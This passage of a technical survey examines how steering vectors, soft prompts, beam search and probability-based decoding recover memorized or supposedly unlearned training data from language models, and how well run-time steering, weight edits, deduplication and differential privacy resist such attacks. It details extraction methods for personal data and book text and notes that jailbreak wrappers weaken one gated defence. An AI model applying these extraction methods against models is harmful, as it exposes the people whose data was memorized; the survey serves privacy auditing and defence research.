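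The AUC was 0.75 for the unlearned model, 0.92 with steering and 0.98 for the original model, so steering closed about three quarters of the gap that unlearning had opened. The AUC measures how well an answer's frequency indicates whether it is correct, not the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. For a few questions, steering made the correct answer slightly rarer.

The vector is very unlikely to have supplied these answers, because the experimenters computed it from questions alone and never adjusted it toward a keyword. It might still have made names from the books more likely in general, which would help with any question about Harry Potter. Steering each question with a vector computed from a different question would show how much of the gain is specific to the question. The researchers also tried several layers and steering strengths, and they don't mention using separate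 questions to choose among them, so 0.92 may be slightly too high.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the same unlearned model with a similar steering method, which adds random noise to the embeddings of the names instead of replacing them. They measured the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduced in the right order. Steering raised this share from 0.568 to 0.650, compared with 0.973 for the original model. A typed instruction to play an absolutely obedient agent raised it to 0.779, so much of the knowledge was accessible without any vector.

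### Why the method failed on fictitious authors

The other two tests of anonymized steering failed. One used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then make it unlearn some of them. Seyitoğlu and colleagues asked 40 questions about two forgotten authors, and for almost all the questions, steering made the correct answer less frequent or left its frequency unchanged. The second test used ROME, which edits a model's weights to replace one fact with a false one. Steering made the false answer less likely but did not bring back the true one. When the true answer did rank among the likely tokens, as it did for Go Hyeon-jeong's mother tongue, the name itself was a strong hint.

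Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the subject. A model learns about Harry Potter from books, articles and blog posts, which connect him to his best friend in many ways. Steering might reactivate enough of these connections to recover the friend's name. An invented author's birthplace may appear in only one sentence, so steering would have no other connections to reactivate. But the experiments also differed in the model, the unlearning method and the stage of training at which the model had learned the facts, so they cannot isolate the effect of breadth.

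Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, later recovered narrow facts of exactly this kind. They fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, on TOFU and made them unlearn two authors, mainly by training them to prefer replies like "I don't know". To build a steering vector, they took the same fine-tuned model, made a copy unlearn different authors, and measured how this changed the hidden states on questions about those authors. The average change at each layer, scaled to length one, gives a direction $g_\ell$. They then subtracted it from the hidden states of the model they were testing:

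$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell - \alpha \lVert h_\ell \rVert\, g_\ell$$

Steering three consecutive layers recovered about half of the lost performance in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma. Random vectors of the same strength had much smaller effects. Xiang's team found the same pattern with two other unlearning methods, neither of which teaches the model to say "I don't know".

Narrow facts can therefore survive unlearning in a form that steering can recover. The two methods' vectors probably represent different things. The vector from an anonymized question points toward a subject, whereas the one Xiang and colleagues obtained represents the suppression itself, which the model seems to apply in much the same way to every forgotten author. The breadth explanation may still be right for vectors that point toward a subject.

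The recovery figures are closer to an upper limit than to what a realistic attack would recover. Xiang's team chose the strength $\alpha$ and the number of layers using the forgotten questions themselves. Their method also requires the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly. The method is therefore more useful to a developer checking whether unlearning worked than to an outsider.

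Chen, Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation for why TOFU facts are hard to recover. A developer who unlearns TOFU has the exact text that taught the model those facts, while nobody has a complete list of the pages from which Llama 2 learned about Harry Potter. Their results for well-known real people, whom models also learn about from many sources, fit both explanations. After unlearning 30 people by gradient ascent, Llama 3 scored 0.274 on questions about ten of them. Steering raised the score to 0.538, compared with 0.794 for the original model. To distinguish the two explanations, one could fine-tune a model on many varied texts about a single invented author, then unlearn the author using either all of the texts or only a few.

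### When the vector supplies the answer

A vector trained on the answer is a much less reliable test. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) placed soft prompts after TOFU questions and trained each one to produce the correct answer. If training failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. As a control, they repeated this on models that had never been fine-tuned on TOFU. The control is especially clean for Llama 2, which was released before TOFU's fictitious authors were created. The table shows the average number of vectors needed.

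| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never fine-tuned on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Fine-tuned, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. With more training, one or two vectors were enough to produce every answer. The soft prompts evidently supplied the answers to the models that had never seen those answers, as fitted vectors do with other new text. Someone who tested only the unlearned models could have concluded that all seven unlearning methods had failed.

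The results also do not show that the seven methods worked, because the test could not distinguish the fine-tuned models, which had learned the answers, from models that had not. A graded score might distinguish them better, but Chen, Xu and colleagues did not try one.

One way to keep a soft prompt from supplying the answer itself is to leave the answer out of its training target. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, trained soft prompts on TOFU to make the model begin with "Sure, the answer is" and then continue on its own. This target is the same for every question, so it contains no details such as a fictional author's birthplace or the title of a book. They report that these attacks extract significantly more information from unlearned models than direct questions do.

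A question counted as answered if any of many attempts contained the right answer. Under this rule, a model that guesses correctly 5 percent of the time would succeed on more than 99 percent of questions with 100 independent attempts at each ($1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$). So besides keeping the answer out of the vector, the tester needs to know how often a model without the data would guess correctly.

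Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, propose that tests should add as little information to the model as possible. By that standard, a steering vector computed from anonymized questions or from other authors is a much better test than a soft prompt trained on each answer.

### Comparison with a retrained model

The natural baseline for unlearning is a model trained the same way but without the forget set. This is practical with TOFU because its invented authors appear only in the fine-tuning data. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the benchmark's retrained baseline as a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. An equivalent baseline for Harry Potter would require retraining Llama 2 from scratch without the books or anything written about them.

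A retrained model can do surprisingly well on questions about authors it has never seen. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports ROUGE-L scores of about 0.40 to 0.44 for retrained models on the forgotten authors, where 1 is a perfect match. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, so part of the score comes from answers repeating phrases in the question. But *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a retrained model frequently gave correct answers, including some that are hard to guess.

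The invented authors in TOFU apparently resemble one another enough for a model to learn what a typical answer looks like. Feng and colleagues confirmed this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU. Fine-tuning it on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors also significantly raised its accuracy on questions about the others.

In a fair test, the experimenter would apply the same steering procedure to the unlearned and the retrained model and compare their final scores, because comparing gains can be misleading. Suppose an unlearned model answers 3 percent of the questions and a retrained one 15 percent, because unlearning has stopped the first model from guessing. If steering brings both to 20 percent, the unlearned model has gained 17 points and the retrained model only 5, but this is not evidence that the unlearned model contains more of the tested information.

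Guessing could also have inflated the recovery that Xiang and colleagues measured. When they fine-tuned Qwen and applied unlearning in English, its score on the forgotten authors fell from 93 to about 3, and steering brought it back to around 50. Their main results include random vectors but no model retrained without the authors, so it is unclear how much of the recovery such a model could match. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation for the 90 percent recovery in Gemma.

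### From keywords to passages

Seyitoğlu and colleagues recovered keywords, in answers of at most ten tokens. "Ron" and "Ron Weasley" both counted as correct answers to the question about Harry Potter's best friend. These names appear in reviews, encyclopedias and fan sites as well as in the novels, so a model can produce them without having memorized any sentence from the novels. Xiang and colleagues also measured facts rather than wording, using a separate model to judge whether an answer meant the same as the true one.

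A method that restores a keyword may barely raise the probability of a whole passage. Suppose a model gave each token of a memorized 50-token passage a probability of 90 percent, and unlearning reduced this to 50 percent. If steering restored only the first token's probability, the passage would still have a probability of about $10^{-15}$, compared with 0.005 before unlearning. A change at the first token can affect later ones through attention, as it did in GPT-2, but the Harry Potter experiment did not test this. Its results therefore do not show whether the novels' text survived unlearning.

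Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how closely a model reproduced the wording of news articles from a benchmark called MUSE. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the articles, unlearned them, and gave the model the beginning of each one. Before unlearning, the model's continuations had a ROUGE-L score of 56.3 out of 100, and three of the five existing unlearning methods reduced this to 0.3 or less. New output heads trained on hidden states scored much higher than the unlearned models, including on articles not used to train the heads.

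This is the most direct evidence that article text survives unlearning, but a new head could raise the score just by restoring normal writing, without recovering any memorized text. Any fluent continuation of a news story shares some words with the real one, so a score near zero means the model has practically stopped writing news. Each head also has as many trainable parameters as the model's own output head, about 131 million in Llama 2, far more than any steering vector. The main results don't include a retrained model, which would show how much of the increase comes from ordinary prediction.

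In a separate test, Reisizadeh and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the unlearned models on a small part of the forget set. Two of the models then scored 73.2 and 78.9 on verbatim text, compared with 56.3 for the original model before unlearning. Because their scores were higher than the original's, at least some of that text must have come from the new training.

A cleaner test for verbatim text would combine a shared vector with the prefix-suffix test. The experimenter would train one vector for the unlearned model and another for a retrained model, both on articles from the retain set, then apply them to prefixes from the forget set and measure the probability of each true suffix in each model. If the suffixes were far more probable in the unlearned model, the difference would have to come from that model's weights, because neither vector was trained on the forgotten articles. Nobody appears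 to have published such an experiment.

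## The same vectors used to suppress memorized text

Researchers can also train a vector to make a frozen model reproduce less of its training text, or subtract one that makes it reproduce more. This takes far less compute than retraining, but it doesn't change the weights, so any training text they encode is still there.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes two goals that are often called unlearning. Removal eliminates the effect of particular data on the weights, most reliably by retraining without that data. Suppression makes the model less likely to output certain content. Neither guarantees the other. The weights may still encode a suppressed phone number, and a model retrained without the number could still produce it by chance, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

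If a defence only suppresses memorized text, an attacker might get the text back by training a new vector with the defence in place. None of the five main defences described here has clearly withstood this attack, and nobody reports trying it on at least four of them.

### A soft prompt that holds the loss at a threshold

Ozdayi and colleagues, whose soft prompt raised GPT-Neo's extraction rate, also trained one to lower it. This second prompt is a single vector that the operator of a hosted model places before every prefix a user sends. Longer soft prompts worked no better.

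Training uses the model's average loss per token on memorized suffixes, $\mathcal{L}$, and a threshold $\theta$. With step size $\eta$, each update to the vector $v$ is

$$v \leftarrow \begin{cases} v + \eta\,\nabla_v \mathcal{L} & \text{if } \mathcal{L} < \theta \\ v - \eta\,\nabla_v \mathcal{L} & \text{if } \mathcal{L} > \theta \end{cases}$$

The first line makes the suffixes less probable and the second makes them more probable, so the loss settles near the threshold $\theta$. Training stops when the average loss over a full pass reaches $\theta$. Raising the loss without limit would probably ruin the model's output.

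Ozdayi and colleagues measured the damage to ordinary predictions by perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, as before, not the threshold. The table gives perplexity on held-out Pile text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

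| Model | Threshold | Exact extraction rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | No defence | 16.9% | 15.7 |
| | 1.25 | 3.1% | 16.6 |
| | 1.5 | 0.6% | 17.5 |
| | 1.75 | 0.1% | 19.7 |
| GPT-2 124M | No defence | 0.4% | 30.3 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | No defence | 45.0% | 9.2 |
| | 0.5 | 10.8% | 9.8 |
| | 0.75 | 2.2% | 10.3 |
| | 1 | 1.0% | 10.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | No defence | 1.9% | 17.2 |

At the highest threshold, the larger model's extraction rate falls from 45.0 to 1.0 percent and its perplexity rises by 16.9 percent. It then completes fewer passages than GPT-2, which never trained on the Pile, so the vector probably also suppresses some suffixes that a model could guess without memorizing them.

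The threshold suggests that memorization still affects the probabilities the model assigns to the text. A loss of 1 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-1}$, or 37 percent, while a perplexity of 10.8 on held-out text corresponds to about 9 percent. Some of this gap must come from the benchmark's stock wording, which is easy to predict. But the exact extraction rate counts a suffix as safe if a single token is wrong, so the vector can lower that rate while leaving the suffix much more probable than new text.

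Ozdayi and colleagues tested the defence only with plain prefixes and greedy decoding. They did not run their own attack against it, because the attack requires access to the weights and the defence is meant for users who can only send text. They also did not test longer prefixes or sampling many continuations, which such users could still try.

### Steering with random features

Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked the open model Gemma-2-9B-IT for the opening lines of 40 well-known books. They steered it with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many directions, ideally one for each recognizable topic or style. For each of 100 runs, they randomly chose one of 131,072 features, one of three layers, and a strength between −100 and 100, rather than looking for a feature connected with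 memorization.

Strengths beyond about 50, positive or negative, sharply reduced the overlap between the model's answer and the true opening. This happened at all three layers, and no particular feature stood out. The effect therefore doesn't seem specific to memorized text. A large push in almost any direction disrupts the model, which impairs its ability to recite text along with other abilities.

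The model also became worse at paraphrasing news sentences. Its score on METEOR, which measures overlap with a reference text and gives credit for synonyms, fell from 33.6 to 21.9 with steering at layer 31, and to 13.9 at layer 9. These scores are averages that include steering too weak to suppress much. The abstract's claim of "minimal degradation" fits the logic and yes/no questions better, where steering at layer 31 left scores close to normal.

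Some features also changed the subject of the output. When Suri and colleagues steered with a feature for San Francisco, the model responded to the Harry Potter request by describing a chilly morning in that city. They recommend steering at late layers, with strengths between 50 and 100, and using features that do not change the style of the output. They tested the method with one plainly worded request per book and did not test it against an attacker.

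### Subtracting the leakage direction

Marchyok and colleagues used more specific vectors, which they had already trained to raise the probability of personal data. As a defence, they subtracted these vectors from GPT-Neo's hidden states and repeated the extraction attacks. The table shows how many distinct training items the attacks found before and after subtraction.

| Data and prompts | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Names |
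|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, start marker | 716 → 677 | 135 → 124 | 4,017 → 3,090 |
| TREC, optimized | 741 → 627 | 137 → 45 | 4,399 → 1,951 |
| Enron, start marker | 2,428 → 2,174 | 1,957 → 1,767 | 21,651 → 18,089 |
| Enron, optimized | 2,363 → 0 | 2,040 → 0 | 21,884 → 366 |

The paper's headline figure of 3,562 fewer records is for names in the Enron emails, extracted with the start marker. This is a 16 percent reduction, and names are the type of data a model can most easily match by chance. With the same prompts, the number of extracted email addresses and phone numbers fell by only 5 to 10 percent. The suppression in the last row was nearly total, but the model's text was degenerate, so the result is little evidence about privacy. Marchyok and colleagues judged the text in the other settings to be of good quality, but they did so by reading examples and did not measure it.

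An attacker could make up for a 10 percent reduction by generating about one and a half times as many texts, based on the growth that Keum and colleagues measured on Enron. An attacker who can change hidden states could even more easily add the same vectors back at the same places, which would cancel the defence exactly. Marchyok and colleagues did not train new vectors to overcome the subtraction.

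### A gate that limits where steering applies

A constant vector changes the model's predictions even when the model isn't reciting anything. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, therefore use one direction to detect likely recitation and another to correct it. To find these directions, they compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the memorized text, such as an early checkpoint from the same training run. For each token they compute

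$$\omega_t = \log p_{\text{model}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models predict "is" easily, so $\omega_t$ is close to zero there. It is large at the digits if the first model has learned them and the second has not.

The correction to a hidden state $h_t$ has the form $-\beta\,(u^\top h_t)\,v$, where $u$ is the detecting direction, $v$ the correcting direction and $\beta$ the strength. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that shows how a small change in $h_t$ would affect the log-probability of the tokens with positive $\omega_t$. To a first approximation, the correction changes that log-probability by

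$$-\beta\, u^\top M v, \qquad M = \sum_t h_t\, g_t^\top$$

with the sum over the positions where $\omega_t$ is positive. Zhang and colleagues choose the $u$ and $v$ that make $u^\top M v$ as large as possible, while fixing the size of $u$'s typical response to other tokens. A standard matrix decomposition gives the answer directly, without repeated training steps. When the model runs, it applies the correction only if $u^\top h_t$ exceeds a threshold, usually one that about 10 percent of positions in calibration text would exceed. The reference model is no longer necessary at that stage.

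For the Pythia models, they used a variant that contrasts the two kinds of position directly. The table compares this variant with methods that suppress neurons or change weights. It shows the share of Pile passages whose last 40 tokens the model reproduced after a 32-token prefix. The high starting rates suggest that the passages were chosen because they were easy to extract.

| Method | Pythia-2.8B, reproduced | Perplexity | Pythia-6.9B, reproduced | Perplexity |
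|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.9% | 21.8 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Gated steering | 6.9% | 28.3 | 7.0% | 29.2 |
| Slimming (neurons) | 14.5% | 23.4 | 33.5% | 18.9 |
| Dura (weights) | 6.9% | 35.5 | 14.7% | 23.3 |
| Balanced Subnet (weights) | 5.9% | 31.5 | 86.7% | 17.2 |

For the smaller model, gated steering has the lowest perplexity of the methods that suppress about as much text. For the larger model, it suppresses the most text but raises perplexity by 50 percent, while Dura leaves 14.7 percent of passages unsuppressed and raises perplexity by 20 percent. The results on fine-tuned models are also mixed. When Zhang and colleagues allowed each method to reduce the model's usefulness by at most a tenth, gated steering reduced memorization of maths problems the most, by about a third. On dialogue, it reduced memorization by about half, while the best unlearning methods reduced it by 82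 to 96 percent.

Near copies are harder to suppress than exact ones. In one test on Pythia-2.8B, weak steering reduced exact reproduction from 53.5 to 24.8 percent, while the share of outputs close in meaning but not exact rose from 30.7 to 35.6 percent.

The clearest failures involve repeated data. Zhang and colleagues added 100 invented customer records to Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data, with one, three or eight copies of each. A record counted as extracted if the model gave its email address, phone number and account number. The table shows the results at a high steering strength.

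| Copies of each record | Extracted, no defence | Extracted, with steering | Maths accuracy, no defence | Maths accuracy, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 59.7% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 77% | 1% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 84% | 60.0% | 47.3% |

With three copies of each record, the defence worked but reduced the model's accuracy by almost two thirds. With eight copies, it mostly failed. A stricter gate, which steers only after two consecutive positions exceed the threshold, preserved more accuracy but left 35 percent of the three-copy records extractable.

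Zhang and colleagues tested steering only against text-prompt attacks. In the settings where steering helped, it typically cut the attacks' success rate by half or more. They did not test an attacker with a trained vector, and they state that the method does not remove information from the weights.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tests a related gate on questions that a model is supposed to have forgotten. Wrapping the questions in jailbreak text, which is designed to get around safeguards, lowered the share that activated the gate only from 86 to 74 percent. Steering also made the forgotten text less probable than comparable unseen text. As a result, several standard tests of whether a text was in the training data dropped to an AUC of about 0.25. An attacker who noticed this could reverse the tests' guesses and reach 0.75, so suppressing a text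 too strongly can reveal that it was in the training data.

### Editing the first token of a suffix

Yang and colleagues tested a defence that changes the weights. They adapted ROME, which adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix to change a single association. For instance, for the prefix "Living without an aim is like", the edit makes the model less likely to continue with "sailing", the first word of the memorized suffix. A different first token should then make the rest of the output depart from the memorized text.

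The abstract of *CoSPED* reports a reduction from 65.2 to 1.6 percent, but the first figure is the rate of matching all 50 suffix tokens and the second is the rate of matching the first five. In the paper's own comparison, the five-token rate fell from 85.2 to 1.6 percent and the 50-token rate from 63.9 percent to zero. The attack from *Ethicist* did no better against the edited model.

The longer Yang and colleagues edited the model, the less accurately it predicted the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell from 27.7 to 26.0 percent in the version they chose, and to 12.5 percent after about three times as much editing.

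Yang and colleagues tested the edited model on 1,000 passages but do not say how many passages they edited, or whether these were the same ones. If they were, the defence requires a list of every passage that needs protection. They also do not say whether they trained a new soft prompt on the edited model. This is a serious omission, because the attacker they assume has full access to the weights and could easily train one.

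The exact extraction rate is also a poor test of an edit to the first token. If the first token is wrong, the suffix counts as protected even if the model could still reproduce the other 49. An attacker could try the ten most likely first tokens, or add "sailing" to the prefix and let the model continue from there. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) gives some reason to expect such attacks to work. After ROME edits meant to delete single facts, attackers who could submit 20 candidate answers recovered 38 percent of the facts with access to the model's internals and 29 percent without it. A modified edit reduced the 38 percent rate to 2.4 percent, but the paper's defence against attackers without that access was not effective.

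### Why run-time defences do not protect downloaded weights

A soft prompt or steering vector is separate from the model's weights. In a hosted service, the operator applies it on its own computers, so a user who can only send text cannot switch it off. Someone who downloads the weights can run the original model without it, and needs no training or skill to defeat the defence this way.

A developer could instead build some of these vectors into the weights before releasing them. Marchyok and colleagues added a leakage vector to the embedding of the start marker, and a developer could add a protective vector in the same place. The correction used by Zhang and colleagues, without its gate, also amounts to a small change to the next weight matrix. People who download the model could then no longer simply leave the defence out, but they could still train a new vector to counteract it.

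### Deduplication and differentially private training

Other defences act before or during training, so that the weights encode less of the text. Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that this reduces privacy risks. Repetition also mattered for the invented customer records. Without a defence, the model reproduced all 100 in full when the training data contained eight copies of each, but none when it contained one. Deduplication doesn't prevent all memorization, because a model can memorize a passage from a single copy, and removing duplicate files can miss stock text repeated across different files, such as licence notices.

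Differentially private training does come with a guarantee. At each step, the developer limits how much any one training example can contribute to the update and then adds random noise. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one example is blank in $D'$, and let $A$ be the training procedure. Then for any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

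and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained an open model with one billion parameters this way from the start, with $\varepsilon \le 2$ and a negligible $\delta$. Suppose an attacker would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret from a model that never saw it. If the secret occurs in only one training sequence, the chance with VaultGemma is at most about 7.4 in a million ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). This limit applies to every attack on the weights, including vectors not yet invented. A vector fitted to the secret could presumably still make VaultGemma produce it, but the attacker would already have to know the secret.

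When Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples, they detected no memorized suffixes, exact or approximate. But VaultGemma is much weaker than an ordinary Gemma model of the same size, scoring 11.2 percent on a trivia benchmark compared with 39.8 percent. They judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

The guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each repeat of a sequence counts separately. Some documents could occur up to seven times in the training mixture. For a secret that occurs in seven sequences, the general bound loosens from $e^2$ to $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, which is practically no protection. This is a worst case, and the tests showed no sign of such leakage, but the weaker bound is why private training still benefits from deduplication.

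Marchyok and colleagues also tried their attack on a copy of GPT-Neo fine-tuned with differential privacy, at a weaker setting of $\varepsilon = 8$. This is the closest anyone has come to testing a defence against newly trained vectors, assuming the vectors were trained on the protected model, as the method normally requires. With the start marker, private fine-tuning reduced the number of Enron email addresses they extracted from 2,428 to 91, and steering raised it only to 112. Phone numbers fell from 1,957 to 568. Many of those 568 may come from GPT-Neo's original training, which included the Enron emails and had no privacy protection.

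## What the attacker needs and what is gained over plain prompting

Since run-time defences don't protect downloaded weights, the risk from learned vectors depends largely on who can access the model's internals. It also depends on what the attacker already knows, which may be a whole passage, its opening or a sample of the training data. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, rule out soft-prompt attacks on hosted models because training the soft prompt requires the model's gradients and a lot of its training data. Their attack uses only the probabilities of the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The table compares this attack with learned vectors and plain prompting.

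| Method | Access to the model | What the attacker already has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector fitted to one string | Weights and gradients | The whole string | No new text |
| Shared soft prompt (Ozdayi and colleagues) | Weights and gradients to train, embedding inputs to use | Thousands of training passages and the target's prefix | 54.3% of benchmark suffixes instead of 45.0% |
| Soft-prompt generator (Wang and colleagues) | As above | As above | 65.1% instead of 46.0%, some of it perhaps from the generator |
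| Soft prompt for phone numbers (Kim and colleagues) | As above | 128 training records and the person's other details | Correct number for 1.3% of records, instead of 0.05% or less |
| Leakage steering (Marchyok and colleagues) | Weights, gradients and hidden states | Nothing | Typically about 2% more real records |
| Steering with anonymized questions (Seyitoğlu and colleagues) | Weights and hidden states | A question on the forgotten subject | Correct keywords that stand out better from wrong ones |
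| Beam search | Token probabilities | The prefix | Suffixes that greedy decoding misses, among many candidates |
| Membership decoding (Chen and Shokri) | Probabilities of the top 20 tokens | The prefix and a small reference model | A few suffixes in which greedy decoding gets one or two tokens wrong |
| Repeated sampling | Text only | The prefix | The right suffix among 100 samples for 67% of benchmark prefixes |

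A fitted vector gives its maker no new text, but anyone else who has the vector and the same model can use it to recover the passage. Fitted vectors can still serve as evidence about a suspected passage. A publisher could compare how easily vectors can be fitted to a novel it owns and to similar text from outside the training data, though comparing log-probabilities would show much the same with less work.

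The other learned vectors can reveal text that the attacker has never seen. Some of them require samples of the training data, but these are easy to get for models trained on public collections such as the Pile. Most also require the beginning of the target text. Chen and Shokri suggest that an attacker might take it from a partly leaked document or one with the personal details blacked out.

### Who has access

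Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train any of these vectors. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can too, but may find it harder to get samples of the training data. Developer staff who can read the training data have no need to extract it, but an employee or contractor who can run the model without access to its training set might learn something from a shared vector. Auditors, who may have both the weights and a list of suspected strings, are the most likely to benefit from fitted vectors, as long as they can also find matched controls.

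Some server software gives part of this access to people who don't have the weights. vLLM is a common open-source program for running language models on servers. Its documentation, *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, describes an option that lets users send the server one embedding-sized vector per position and mix these vectors with ordinary text in a chat message. The operator must switch the option on, and the documentation advises doing so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the program. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same feature in NVIDIA's server software and recommends it for privacy, since a client can convert a confidential prompt to embeddings before sending it. AWS documents the feature for vLLM on its own chips.

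A user of such a server could apply a soft prompt but would have to train it elsewhere, because the server returns text and not gradients. If the server runs an unmodified open model, the attacker can download that model instead. Sending a soft prompt to the server would matter more if it ran a private model that a company had fine-tuned from an open one. An attacker could train the soft prompt on the open model and use it on the private one, which might have memorized the company's documents. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. Soft prompts can depend closely on the model they were trained for, but a fine-tuned model is usually much closer to its original than two separately trained models are to each other.

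An attacker who can supply only input embeddings can't steer the middle layers, but this access would be enough for the version of leakage steering that changes only the first token at the first layer.

### The nine-point gain against repeated sampling

Ozdayi and colleagues' soft prompt gained about nine points over greedy decoding, the weakest form of plain prompting because it produces only one continuation. A fair comparison gives attackers with and without a vector the same number of attempts and the same number of final answers.

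A soft prompt still helps when the attacker must give one final answer. In the *Ethicist* experiments, attackers with and without a soft prompt each chose one answer from 100 samples, and an ordinary soft prompt added 9.5 points, about the same as under greedy decoding. The beam search results, which come from two different studies, show a similar gap.

The gain almost disappears if the attacker can check all 100 candidates. The right suffix was among them for 67 percent of prefixes without a learned vector and 69 percent with the *Ethicist* soft prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

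Whether an attacker can check candidates depends on the text. Someone looking for a phone number can dial it, and a publisher can compare the output with the book. Someone trying to complete a private letter usually has nothing to compare the output with, so a soft prompt that puts the right answer first gives that attacker a real advantage.

A soft prompt also saves computation. A single greedy output with Ozdayi and colleagues' soft prompt is correct at least as often as the best guess from 100 samples without one. After less than an hour of training on eight GPUs, an attacker would need 10,000 outputs instead of a million to complete 10,000 passages. The training would not be worthwhile for a single passage.

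These comparisons all use the benchmark of heavily copied passages. No study has compared attackers with and without a soft prompt on randomly chosen text while giving both the same sampling budget. Learned vectors compare less favourably on personal data, where most of the gains from leakage steering were smaller than an attacker could expect from generating twice as much text.

### Beam search and near copies

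Plain prompting also looks weaker than it is when researchers count only exact matches. The experiments in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* include copies with small changes. They measure the difference between two texts by the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. If $x$ is the prefix and $y$ the true suffix, the probability of a near copy is

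$$p_{\text{near}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{u\,:\,\operatorname{Lev}(u,\,y)\,\le\,5} p(u \mid x)$$

where the sum runs over every text $u$ within five edits of $y$. There are far too many such texts to score one by one. For a 50-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than a trillion differ from it by at most two replacements. Estimating the sum by sampling is slow as well, and takes about 100,000 samples per passage if the probability is near 0.001.

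Beam search finds the most important terms in the sum with about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. At each step, it keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens. After the last token, it has up to 800 complete continuations and their exact probabilities under top-40 sampling. Adding the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix gives a lower bound on $p_{\text{near}}$.

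This works because a probable suffix consists mostly of the model's top-ranked tokens. A token that doesn't rank first has a probability of at most one half, so a suffix with ten such tokens has a probability of at most $(1/2)^{10}$, which is just under 0.001. A suffix with a probability of 0.001 or more can therefore differ from the top-ranked token at no more than nine of its 50 positions. By the same reasoning, it can use a token from outside the top ten at most twice. Beam search can still drop the right continuation and so miss some extractable text.

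A passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows how much a test for exact matches can miss. Llama 1 13B gives the true suffix a probability of 14 percent, but greedy decoding produces a slightly different version, so the standard test counts it as a failure. Beam search found the exact suffix and near copies of it, which have a combined probability of 72 percent.

For OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, the experimenters found these extraction rates:

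| | Exact copies | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search, total probability at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

On Wikipedia text from after the model's training cutoff, the rates stayed close to zero, so few of these matches are likely to be lucky guesses. Beam search more than doubles the exact rate without any learned vector. But this rate counts any suffix with a probability of 0.001 or more, so it isn't directly comparable to a soft prompt's success rate with one answer. An attacker who doesn't know the suffix would still have to pick it out of hundreds of candidates. The experimenters also describe a version of the search that discards every continuation more than five edits from the true suffix. Only an auditor could use this version, because it requires the true suffix.

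Near copies also make the nine-point gain harder to interpret. In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* counted as extractable only when near copies were included. Many of the differences from the original text are trivial, such as a space after a dash. A soft prompt that corrected such details would raise the exact extraction rate while revealing almost nothing new. Ozdayi and colleagues did not check how many of their newly completed passages had already been near copies.

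### An attack that uses only token probabilities

Chen and Shokri try to correct greedy decoding's mistakes without changing the model's input. At each step, they compare the target model $f$ with a smaller reference model $h$ that has memorized less. A candidate token $v$ gets the score

$$S(v) = \frac{2\,p_f(v \mid x)}{(1+\alpha)\,p_h(v \mid x) + (1-\alpha)}$$

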